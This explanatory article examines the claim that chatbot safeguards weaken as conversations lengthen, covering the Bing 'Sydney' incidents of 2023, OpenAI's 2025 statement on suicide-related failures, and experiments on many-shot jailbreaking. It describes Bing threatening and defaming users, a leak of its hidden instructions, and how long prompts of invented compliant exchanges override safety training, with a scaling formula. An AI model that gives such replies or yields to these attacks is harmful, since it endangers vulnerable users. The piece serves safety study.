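# The claim that chatbot safeguards weaken in long conversations

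## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

The claim is that a chatbot's protections against harmful replies work less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Two companies made it widely known. In February 2023, after the chatbot in its Bing search engine had begun to produce strange and hostile messages, Microsoft linked such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the product's first week. Fortune (2023) described one exchange in which the bot told a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry". In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a similar statement about conversations with people at risk of suicide. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows.

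### How a chatbot reads a conversation

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model keeps no record of the user between requests. Each request is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, so the surrounding software has to resend the earlier messages every time. In the guide's example, a knock-knock joke, the developer gets the chatbot's second line by submitting the opening "knock knock", the chatbot's own "Who's there?" and the user's "Orange" together.

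A model's context is all the text it reads before writing its next reply. Another developer guide, *Context windows* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the space available for this text to a working memory. Each reply is added to the context for the next one. When the model writes its hundredth reply, its context contains the previous ninety-nine, including any bad ones.

A model's context is finite, and chat applications handle the limit in different ways. Some drop the oldest text first, as Anthropic notes, and others replace the early part of a conversation with a summary. A warning sign from the first hour may therefore still be visible to the user but no longer be in the model's context.

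Conversation length has no single unit. A turn is one message from either the user or the chatbot, but some sources count a question and its answer as one turn. Microsoft did so when it capped Bing at 5 turns per session (one continuous conversation), which allowed ten messages. Depth is how far into a conversation a message comes. A test that runs to a depth of 101 messages may contain only 51 chatbot replies.

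### Safety training and filters

Developers train a model in two broad stages before the public uses it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first stage teaches the model to predict text from a very large dataset, which leaves it able to imitate all kinds of characters. The second stage, post-training, uses curated conversations, human feedback and written principles to teach it to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. OpenAI, for instance, trains ChatGPT to direct a person who expresses suicidal intent towards professional help.

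Safety training produces a tendency that the context can strengthen or weaken. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant character. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout a conversation, and only the context changes. The word "degrade" can therefore mislead, because here it means that the same training has less effect on one text than on another. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports that most safety training uses short examples with a single harmful request. A weaker effect in long conversations is plausible because they look unlike the examples from which the model learned to refuse.

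A filter is a separate program that labels text safe or unsafe, so that the company can block unsafe text. OpenAI runs filters on ChatGPT's replies in addition to training the model. Its 2025 statement connected conversation length with the model's training, but attributed failures to block content to filters that underestimate its severity. A harmful reply late in a conversation can therefore involve two failures, one in the model that wrote it and one in the filter that let it through. A company also decides how much of the conversation its filter examines. A filter that checks only the latest reply does not process the long conversation, but it will miss anything that only the earlier messages make dangerous.

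### Three statements in one

The claim combines three statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Safeguards fail more often late in conversations than early.
- Length is the cause.
- Long conversations are unusual.

Failure rates at different depths can settle the first question. Salmani and Lewis measured this directly in three models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each a harmful request (one about medical treatment, one about weapons) and had a second copy of the same model play a persistent user. A filter graded every reply. At the first reply, between 85% and 100% were safe, depending on the model and the request. At a depth of 101 messages, 15% to 44% were safe.

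Those figures do not establish the second statement, as Salmani and Lewis say. As their conversations went on, the number of messages, the requests made so far and the chatbot's own earlier replies increased together. To show that length is the cause, an experimenter has to vary the length and hold the other factors constant.

The third statement is about people's habits, so no experiment on a model can support it. It comes from the companies' wording. OpenAI contrasted long interactions with "common, short exchanges", and Microsoft told its users that most of them would not run into the problem. Usage records can test the statement, but the answer depends on what is counted. If 99 of every 100 conversations have 10 replies and one has 200, long conversations make up 1% of all conversations and about 17% of all replies. The share of people who have ever had a long conversation is a third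 figure, which could be much higher than 1%.

### Four explanations that look alike

If the harmful replies in a set of transcripts tend to come late, at least four causes could explain the pattern.

One is length itself: the more text a model has to process, the worse it does, whatever the text contains. Anthropic warns of a general effect of this sort, which it calls "context rot", in which accuracy and recall decline as the context grows. But the size of the effect, and even its direction, can vary. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), which tested factual accuracy rather than safety, found that one model, Qwen2.5, grew less accurate as misleading conversations went on, while another, Phi-4, grew more accurate with length in every type of conversation tried.

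Lengthening a conversation can also dilute it, making unsafe text a smaller proportion of the whole. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effects of length and dilution in a test of 15 filters. They hid a short unsafe passage in harmless encyclopedia text and lengthened the whole from about 250 words to about 32,000. The share of unsafe passages that the filters caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they instead filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage, which kept the unsafe proportion from shrinking, the share fell from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore reduced detection somewhat, and dilution reduced it considerably more. The result concerns filters and may not carry over to the models that write the replies. In an ordinary conversation, more harmless talk adds both length and dilution, so a company could fairly call the combined effect a problem of long conversations.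 The distinction still matters for fixing the problem, because Chen and colleagues could recover much of the loss by having the filter examine the text in smaller pieces.

A second explanation is the conversation's trajectory, meaning its content and direction rather than its length. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects and tracked the models' internal activity for signs of departure from the assistant character. The models stayed close to that character when discussing coding and writing, but drifted well away from it over a similar number of turns in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Drift is a measure of internal state and does not always lead to harm, although Lu and colleagues found harmful replies more common further from the assistant character. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal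 ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) also supports this explanation, and it tests a more directly relevant skill. The researchers placed statements with and without suicidal thoughts at various depths in transcripts and had 49 models classify them. Performance fell with depth, but the content of the preceding conversation, "not length alone", explained the change.

It is less clear how a conversation's trajectory affects a chatbot's replies. The earlier conversation might influence later replies, since a concession stays in the chatbot's context and may lead it to make more. Salmani and Lewis found some support for this. Their chatbots kept getting worse even in stretches where the simulated user's messages became milder, although they point out that a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful aim. But Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message predicted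 a model's position far better than it predicted the change from the previous reply, which suggests that much of the drift comes from what the user has just written. Either way, judging replies one at a time can miss the problem. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* gives the example of small talk that moves towards increasingly detailed descriptions of method, with no single exchange bad enough to trigger a safety check.

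The third explanation is dispersion, in which the chatbot fails to connect warning signs in separate messages, rather than being pushed towards a bad reply by them. A person might mention sleeplessness, later a sense of being a burden, and later still something that sounds like a farewell, none of which is alarming enough on its own. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that signals can be "spread across messages" and that a request that seems ordinary can mean something else after earlier signs of distress.

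Dispersion can occur in a very short conversation. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight scripts in which a user's risk of suicide rises over five messages, and tested each on three chatbots, for 24 cases in total. When they gathered the user's messages into a single prompt, the chatbots gave timely and appropriate direction to real-world help in 21 cases. When the same messages arrived one by one in a normal conversation, the chatbots did so in 12 cases, barely more than the 10 when they saw only the latest message. Great length cannot explain the drop, since the conversations had only five user messages. But the two formats differed in other ways, because the single prompt also included an instruction to consider all the information and left out the chatbot's own replies. The effect was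 largest for ByteDance's Doubao and absent for ChatGPT.

The fourth explanation requires no weakness of any kind to develop during the conversation. A long conversation simply offers more chances to fail. Take an invented failure rate of 0.5% per reply, and let each reply succeed or fail independently of the others. The chance that *n* replies contain at least one failure is then

1 − 0.995ⁿ

If each reply independently has a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% over 10 replies and about 63% over 200. The longer conversation is more likely to contain a failure even though its last reply is as safe as its first. Splitting it into twenty conversations of 10 replies each would still produce one failure on average across the 200 replies.

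That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over many turns, shows that with or without independence, the chance of at least one unsafe reply cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each turn. The paper concludes that small risks can accumulate over a long interaction. But the sum is only an upper limit, and the actual chance can be lower if failures cluster. If one conversation in 200 went wrong at every reply and the other 199 never did, the average failure rate per reply would still be 0.5%, but the share of conversations with a failure would also be 0.5%, at any length. Real failures probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme clustering.

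To tell real weakening from repeated chances to fail, we can measure the risk of failure at each step among conversations that have not yet failed. A rising risk means something is getting worse, while a level risk may mean only that longer conversations give more chances to fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports different patterns across models in a simulated test of patience, where models play people who may give in and eat. For GPT-4o-mini, the risk stayed low and nearly flat. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, it was concentrated in the first two or three simulated minutes, and for Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked early and rose again near the end. Even a level risk can hide weakening in the remaining conversations, because those most prone to failure drop out of the count first.

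Many safety tests report a cruder measure, the share of conversations with any failure, which cannot fall as conversations get longer. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test with three successive messages from users who intend to treat themselves, reports this share separately from the share of conversations in which a safe first reply is followed by an unsafe one. The second figure is more informative, but it still gives the chatbot two more chances to fail. The most useful numbers are the failure rates for the second and third replies, each calculated only from conversations in which all earlier replies were safe.

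The same test applies to the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured. They graded the replies at each depth, so independent failures at a constant rate would have produced a level line, but theirs fell steeply. However, they kept grading after the first unsafe reply. If a chatbot that has given in once tends to keep giving in, a constant chance of a first unsafe reply would be enough to make the line fall. Repeated chances and trajectory can therefore both contribute to a decline, and the line alone is not enough to separate their effects.

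### Whether it is true and whom it serves

A company that blames a safeguard failure on the length of a conversation can be right and still benefit from that explanation. Whether length itself weakens safeguards is therefore a separate question from whether the explanation shifts responsibility from the company to the user. Experiments can help answer the first question, while the second depends on how the company describes the failure, what it knew, and who could have prevented it.

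If experiments fully confirmed that safeguards weaken in long conversations, a company could cite them to suggest that the user had strayed outside normal use. A bereaved family could cite the same experiments to argue that the company knew when its product became unsafe and let the conversation continue, although it controlled the training, filters and session limits. If the experiments instead suggested that long conversations fail more often only because they contain more replies that could fail, the company might have been wrong about the cause in good faith, but it would still have to answer for the failure rate of every reply, early or late.

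## What Microsoft and OpenAI said

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a test version of its new Bing search engine to people on a waiting list. The search engine's chat feature ran on technology from OpenAI. Within days, some testers posted exchanges in which the chatbot argued with them, insulted them or wrote at length about its own feelings.

### The reports about Bing

Willison (2023) collected several early examples in *Bing*, a blog post of 15 February. One user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, insisted that the year was 2022 and, after repeated corrections, wrote "You have not been a good user." When another tester pointed out that it could not retrieve an earlier conversation, the chatbot wrote a long lament about lost memories. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions,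 asked for its honest opinion of him. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and wrote, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first."

Journalists had similar experiences. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* reports that when an Associated Press reporter asked the chatbot about its past mistakes, it compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder. The best-known case was a two-hour conversation on 14 February with a New York Times columnist, who described it in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be alive, then that it loved Roose, and then that he should leave his wife. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the project.

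### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft responded with *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* on the evening of 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared. Most of the text concerns search quality, bugs and feature requests. The company reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-written answers were positive. It explained the strange replies in its discussion of chat, writing that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", Bing could become repetitive, or users could prompt or provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or out of line with "our designed tone".

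Microsoft suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model also tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". Mirroring the user's tone does not require a long session, because a model that copies a hostile tone could do so in its second reply. But Microsoft tied mirroring to long sessions by adding that it took "a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it".

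Microsoft was considering a tool to address the confusion by letting users clear the context and start again. It was also looking at ways to address the mirroring by giving users finer control over the chatbot's style.

Microsoft also wrote that it "didn't fully envision" people using chat for "social entertainment" and for exploring the world more generally. It welcomed this use as a sign of demand and thanked testers for trying the limits of the service, including in "2 hour chat sessions".

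Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of his conversation might both have contributed. Scott said that he did not know why the chatbot had professed love, and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, said that Microsoft had not expected hours-long conversations on personal matters, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Mehdi called the incidents "literally a handful of examples" among the million testers Microsoft had by then. That comparison does not give a failure rate, because it counts only the cases that became public and includes testers who never held a long conversation.

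Some evidence suggests that Microsoft could have known of the behaviour earlier. O'Brien reported that the company had tried a prototype in India, although it was unclear how much Microsoft knew about the chatbot's aggressive replies. Fortune (2023) reported on 24 February that the Sydney chatbot had unsettled users months before the launch. Those complaints do not establish whether long sessions caused the behaviour.

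Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told O'Brien that it was "disingenuous" of Microsoft to treat the failures as a matter of tone, since the chatbot had defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. Microsoft said that the chatbot's style had departed from the design. It did not say that any safeguard had weakened, so Narayanan's objection matters when comparing its statement with OpenAI's.

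### The session cap

On 17 February Microsoft limited each session to 5 question-and-reply turns and each user to 50 a day. Its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, said that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model", but omitted mirroring, the other cause given in the post two days earlier. After the fifth turn, the software prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the context "so the model won't get confused".

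News coverage also merged the causes. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reported that sessions of 15 or more questions confuse the model, which leads to off-tone replies. Microsoft had originally described the user's tone as a separate cause.

The limit of 5 turns was a third of the 15 at which Microsoft had said the trouble began. The company supported it with usage figures, saying that the vast majority of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It gave no failure rate for sessions of 5, 10 or 15 turns, so the announcement does not show why 5 was a safer limit than 10.

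According to *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023), a spokesperson had given another figure that day, saying that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The threshold of "15 or more questions" uses a different unit, since 15 questions and their replies make 30 messages. If Microsoft counted messages from both sides, the two figures together imply that between about 1% and 10% of conversations reached the threshold.

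Within a week, Microsoft loosened the cap to 6 turns a session and 60 a day and began testing a choice of three chat styles, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. The company wrote, "We intend to bring back longer chats," in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It raised the limit to 10 turns and then to 15, the threshold itself, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. By the end of March the limit was 20, as Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported. In June it reached 30 turns a session and 300 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

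Within four months, Microsoft was allowing sessions twice as long as those it had blamed. The company evidently thought it had other ways to control the chatbot. One was to change the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, quoted Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, as saying that the company needed a new version of those instructions before it could raise the limit.

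By April, Microsoft was calling the problem "conversational drift". *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the company's approach to responsible AI, uses the term in its heading for the turn limit. It describes nearly the same symptom as in February: very long sessions can produce replies that are "repetitive, unhelpful, or inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone". It leaves out the figure of 15 questions and both causes suggested in February, and offers no other explanation.

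The April document also describes a method that could have tested the threshold. Microsoft's staff wrote templates for conversations likely to produce harmful content, and a second chatbot used them to play the user in simulated conversations with Bing. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing, then labelled the results, following guidelines that the staff refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Sorting the labels by how many questions had been asked would have shown whether harmful replies became more common after the fifteenth. The document doesn't include results sorted this way.

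### Testing the threshold of 15 questions

The published exchanges provide a rougher check on whether the behaviour appeared only in long sessions. They cannot show how often Bing failed at any given length, because people published their strangest conversations. The counts below include only the user's messages, which correspond to Microsoft's "questions".

| Exchange | User messages published | Where the behaviour appeared |
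|---|---|---|
| Von Hagen's question (Willison) | 1 | A threat, probably in the first reply |
| The lost memory (Willison) | 5 | Expressions of distress from the third reply |
| The dispute over the year (Willison) | 12, possibly with others left out | "You are wasting my time and yours" in reply to the eighth |
| Associated Press (O'Brien) | No full transcript | Defensive after "just a handful of questions"; extreme insults in a long conversation |
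| New York Times (Roose) | 61 | "I want to be alive" in reply to the 16th; the declaration of love in reply to the 44th |

Only the New York Times conversation clearly passed 15 questions before the behaviour began, and only by one. The counts for the shorter cases may be too low. Willison reproduced only highlights of the dispute over the year, and the screenshots of the memory exchange may leave out an earlier part of the session, although a question about "the last session" would be a natural way to open a new one.

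Von Hagen's question was probably the first in his conversation. The chatbot's reply begins "Hello, this is Bing". Under its leaked instructions, the chatbot was supposed to introduce itself that way only at the start of a conversation. Roose's conversation opens with the same words. The greeting is good evidence but not proof, because the chatbot did not always follow its instructions.

The Associated Press conversation partly supports Microsoft's account. The chatbot was defensive early, but O'Brien wrote that it grew more hostile as the reporter pressed it to explain itself, and the comparison with Hitler came in a "long-running" exchange. When the agency asked the chatbot for comment, it replied that it did not recall the conversation and apologised for any misunderstanding. Starting a new conversation seems to have removed the hostility, as one would expect if the accumulated text had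 caused it, but this does not show whether the amount of text or its content was responsible.

The New York Times transcript is long enough to compare replies within one session. Roose began with mild questions. In his third message he asked whether the chatbot's code name was Sydney, and it answered "How did you know that?", breaking a minor rule to keep the name secret. Its replies then stayed fairly ordinary until the 15th message, when Roose introduced the idea of a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. In the 16th he asked the chatbot to speak from that self and to be "as unfiltered as possible", and it replied with the outburst about wanting to be alive.

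In the transcript, Roose asks for dark material and the chatbot supplies it, so the count may not support Microsoft's number as strongly as it seems to. Roose wrote that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone", and that his questions might have created a context that favoured such replies.

The later parts of the conversation don't fit a steady decline either. A filter removed replies to the 21st, 25th and 39th messages while the chatbot was writing them or just after, so at least one safeguard still worked long after the threshold, though not consistently. In the 21st message, Roose asked what destructive acts the shadow self might imagine, and the filter deleted the chatbot's list. Three messages later he called the scenario hypothetical and asked again, and a similar list stayed on the screen. The chatbot asked to change the subject between those two messages and again after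 the 25th.

At the 59th message, Roose asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave a long, ordinary answer about materials, handles and types of debris. The context was almost at its longest, so length alone did not prevent a normal reply. Two messages later, however, the chatbot returned to love, although Roose had not raised it. The earlier declarations remained in the context and probably influenced the ending.

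McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, explained the transcript along these lines. He compared the chatbot to an improvising actor who accepts whatever a partner proposes and builds on it. Microsoft's hidden instructions set the opening role, and Roose's messages rewrote it. When the filter replaced a reply with a refusal, McGregor supposed, the refusal joined the context and pulled the next reply back towards caution. Each new message from Roose then made the refusal a smaller part of that context. On this account, length matters because it lets the user's text outweigh the company's, but what the user's text steers the chatbot towards matters more.

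Other observers suspected that Bing's protections had been weak from the beginning. Willison noted that ChatGPT, which had been public since November 2022, had produced nowhere near the same range of strange replies. OpenAI had trained it on human judgements of its answers. Willison guessed that Microsoft had instead relied on written instructions, including one that asked for "interesting, entertaining and engaging" replies. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a forum post that collected examples from the same week, also blamed poor training. Neither writer had inside knowledge, but their explanation accounts for the short exchanges better than Microsoft's does, because a chatbot with weak protections can fail even in a short conversation.

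After the cap, the updated Bing also declined questions it would previously have answered, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) on 22 February. WHYY reported that it now responded to many questions with "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." Microsoft had therefore changed both the length of sessions and the chatbot's readiness to answer, and either change could explain any drop in hostile replies. A five-turn limit would not have prevented von Hagen's exchange, and the five published messages of the memory exchange would have fitted within it exactly.

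Microsoft's number therefore does not mark where failures begin. It may still fairly describe where the company saw most of the trouble, since the wording did not rule out earlier failures. Readers could confirm this only if Microsoft had published the share of bad replies at each turn of the conversation.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, the same day it was sued by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not name the case in the post, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had led it to publish sooner than planned.

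In a part of the post about where its systems fall short, under the heading "Strengthening safeguards in long conversations", OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges". It said it had "learned over time" that they "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Its proposed explanation was that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

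According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may correctly direct a person to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after "many messages over a long period of time" it could give a reply that the safeguards should prevent. The company called this "exactly the kind of breakdown we are working to prevent".

The example describes a grave failure but does not establish its cause. If every reply carried the same small risk of failure, enough replies would also produce a good answer early and a bad one eventually. The example also does not separate the number of messages from the time over which a person sends them. Two hundred messages make a context of similar length whether they are sent in one night or over three months, if the software keeps them all, but the person's state may change very differently over those periods.

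In the same part of the post, OpenAI admitted the filter failures without mentioning conversation length. It attributed them to a filter that "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing" and said it was adjusting the thresholds at which the filters act. An error of this kind can let through a harmful reply at any point in a conversation, and OpenAI can correct it by adjusting the thresholds, without changing how anyone uses the product.

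OpenAI also gave the example of a hypothetical user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. The company admitted that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and might reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. A user could say all of this in one message, so the example shows that OpenAI knew of weaknesses in short exchanges too, even though it described its safeguards as more reliable there.

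The company also wrote that it wanted protections to last "across multiple conversations", so that a person who expressed suicidal intent in one chat would still get a suitable response in a new one.

In the passage on length, OpenAI did not give failure rates for short or long conversations, or the number of messages at which reliability begins to fall. It also did not say which models were affected or when it found the problem. The phrase "learned over time" implies that OpenAI found it before August 2025, perhaps long before.

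Some of this information may not have existed. But elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with the older GPT-4o. It did not state the original rate or break the improvement down by conversation length. The company could also detect long sessions in some form, because ChatGPT already suggested a break during "very long" ones.

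### The two statements compared

The two statements have less in common than their shared reference to conversation length suggests, although people often cite them together as the same admission.

| | Microsoft, February 2023 | OpenAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Repetitive, unhelpful or off-tone replies | An answer that violates the safeguards, after a correct one earlier |
| Length | 15 or more questions | "Many messages over a long period of time" |
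| Cause | Confusion about the question; mirroring of the user's tone | Possible degradation of parts of the safety training |
| Remedy | A way to clear the context and control style, then a session cap | Stronger safeguards within and across conversations |
| The user | An early tester exploring a new product | A person in distress |

OpenAI's claim is more serious than Microsoft's because it concerns the protections themselves and a risk to life. It is also much harder to test, because OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes for the protections to weaken. If a researcher found no decline after 50 messages, the company could reply that 50 was too few. Microsoft did give a number, and a handful of published conversations was enough to show that the behaviour could start earlier.

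The statements also differ on the user's role in the failure. Microsoft said that users "prompted/provoked" the chatbot and that it reflected their tone. OpenAI did not suggest that the person in its example had pushed for a harmful answer. Both companies, however, described the affected conversations as exceptions.

Microsoft and OpenAI took opposite approaches. Microsoft cleared the context after a few turns, which removes the chatbot's earlier bad replies along with everything else. For a user at risk of suicide, the next session would therefore begin with no record of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI proposed to keep long conversations and make the safeguards work throughout them. This preserves the warning signs but leaves the user exposed to any weakness in the safeguards until OpenAI fixes it. OpenAI did not announce a session cap in the post or explain why it had not chosen one.

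### A later version for AI agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a related problem in a model that works as an agent rather than a chatbot, carrying out a task over many steps with little human involvement. OpenAI had found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", a rollout being one complete run of the model on a task. Training the model specifically to retain instructions produced one that "remained aligned through longer rollouts".

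This version is more precise about the mechanism than the 2025 statement. OpenAI identified a particular ability that declines over a long run and reported that training improved it, which makes it less plausible that such weakening is unavoidable in long contexts. OpenAI again gave no rates or lengths, and forgetting an instruction during a task is different from giving way to a distressed person over weeks of conversation. The agent also had no user whose tone it could mirror at every step, so the kind of provocation Microsoft described in 2023 is unlikely to have caused the lapses.

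## Laboratory experiments on long inputs

Microsoft and OpenAI published no failure rates for short and long conversations. In a laboratory, researchers can write a model's context, vary its length or content, and count the harmful replies. The best-known experiments use an extreme input, a single long prompt filled with examples of an assistant misbehaving. Others are closer to the situation OpenAI described, because they simulate ordinary conversations in which nobody is trying to break the safeguards.

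### Learning from examples

A language model can learn a task from examples in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually translate it. The model's weights do not change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the context. In-context learning generally improves with more examples.

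*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt can override its safety training. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used long "many-shot" prompts containing many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. On Claude 2.0, the technique failed completely with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256.

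Some of the tests requested harmful material, such as disinformation. Others asked yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, or harmless questions to see whether the model would insult the user. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, give the harmful answers to the personality questions. On the requests for harmful material, Claude 2.0 was still becoming more likely to comply when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process).

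Those models date from 2023, and later ones seem to resist such prompts much better. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind *LongGuard*), many-shot prompts succeeded on only about 10% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2024 result now matters mainly for the regular pattern it revealed.

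### The scaling relation

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a simple formula:

negative log-likelihood ≈ C·n^(−α) + K

- **n** is the number of examples in the prompt.
- The **negative log-likelihood** measures how unlikely the model is to give a particular harmful reply. It is the natural logarithm of that reply's probability with the sign reversed, averaged over many requests. A probability of 1% gives 4.6, a probability of 10% gives 2.3, and certainty gives 0.
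- **C** is the part of this resistance that examples can wear down, as it stands with one example in the prompt.
- **α** sets how fast the resistance falls as examples accumulate.
- **K** is the resistance that remains however many examples the prompt contains.

With invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful reply after 4 examples is 8/√4 = 4, so its probability is e^(−4), or about 2%. With 64 examples, the negative log-likelihood falls to 1 and the probability rises to 37%. With 256, they are 0.5 and 61%. Each further gain takes many more examples than the last, but the probability keeps rising. If K were 0.5, the probability would stay below 61% however many examples were added.

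The formula also shows why some defences last longer than others. The table adds two invented defences to the same example, one that doubles C and one that halves α.

| Examples | No defence (C = 8, α = 0.5) | C doubled to 16 | α halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling C makes short prompts very safe, but an attacker could still reach 61% by using 1,024 examples instead of 256. If α were halved instead, the attacker would need 65,536.

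Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised models' initial resistance to harmful replies (C) but did not reduce the rate at which added examples made those replies more likely (α). Training against many-shot prompts specifically had the same result. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes the effect as a delay, because harmful replies still appeared once the prompt was long enough. In these experiments, safety training "degrades" only in that enough contrary examples outweigh it.

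The relation does not give a failure rate directly, because it describes the probability of one particular reply. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of the harmful answer is close to the rate of harmful answers. But a paragraph can be harmful in many different wordings, each very improbable. On the test for insults, the negative log-likelihoods were around 100, which makes any given wording nearly impossible, yet with enough examples the model insulted users almost every time.

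Results on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, followed the same kind of curve. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from examples, including harmful ones. Anil and colleagues therefore suspected that many-shot prompts exploit a model's general ability to learn from context. If so, the weakness would be hard to remove without making the model less useful.

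### Length or content

Each added example also makes the prompt longer, so the relation between the number of examples and the model's behavior cannot show whether the model responds to the examples' content or to the amount of text.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effect of a context's length from that of its contents. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless filler, then made one of 50 clearly harmful requests to models from the Llama and Qwen families. Filling the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 exchanges made little difference to how often the models complied. In the Llama models, harmless exchanges were at least as effective as harmful ones at getting the model to comply, and even filler could match them. The researchers concluded that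 context length was the main factor.

Kim and colleagues' result is on its face the best laboratory support for the claim that length itself weakens safeguards, but it is better evidence that length can help an attack already under way. The success rate did not rise steadily with length. In the tests with question-and-answer examples, it typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, only a page or two, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. The main tests also began with an instruction written to make the model misbehave. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full.

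Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They presented between 4 and 128 examples as earlier turns of a conversation, varying the mix of harmful examples, in which the assistant complied with a harmful request, and harmless ones, in which it helped with an ordinary request. In Llama 3.1, OLMo 3.1 and Gemma 4, compliance with a new harmful request generally rose with the share of harmful examples, so the number of examples was not all that mattered. A fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, rarely complied whatever the mix.

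Harmless examples lowered the odds of compliance in two of the models. Dai and Patel estimated how these odds change as harmless examples accumulate while the number of harmful ones stays fixed. In their statistical model, the odds are proportional to the number of harmless examples plus one, raised to a power estimated from the data. A power of zero would mean that harmless examples have no effect. The estimated power was −0.20 for Gemma, −0.18 for Llama, close to zero for OLMo, and +0.03 for GPT-OSS. At −0.20, going from no harmless examples to 31 halves the odds of compliance, since 32^(−0.20) is 0.5.

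In one condition, with 16 harmful examples and 48 harmless ones, Llama complied with harmful requests about 10 percentage points less often than it did with no examples. A general weakening of safeguards with length cannot explain why these 64 exchanges made the model safer.

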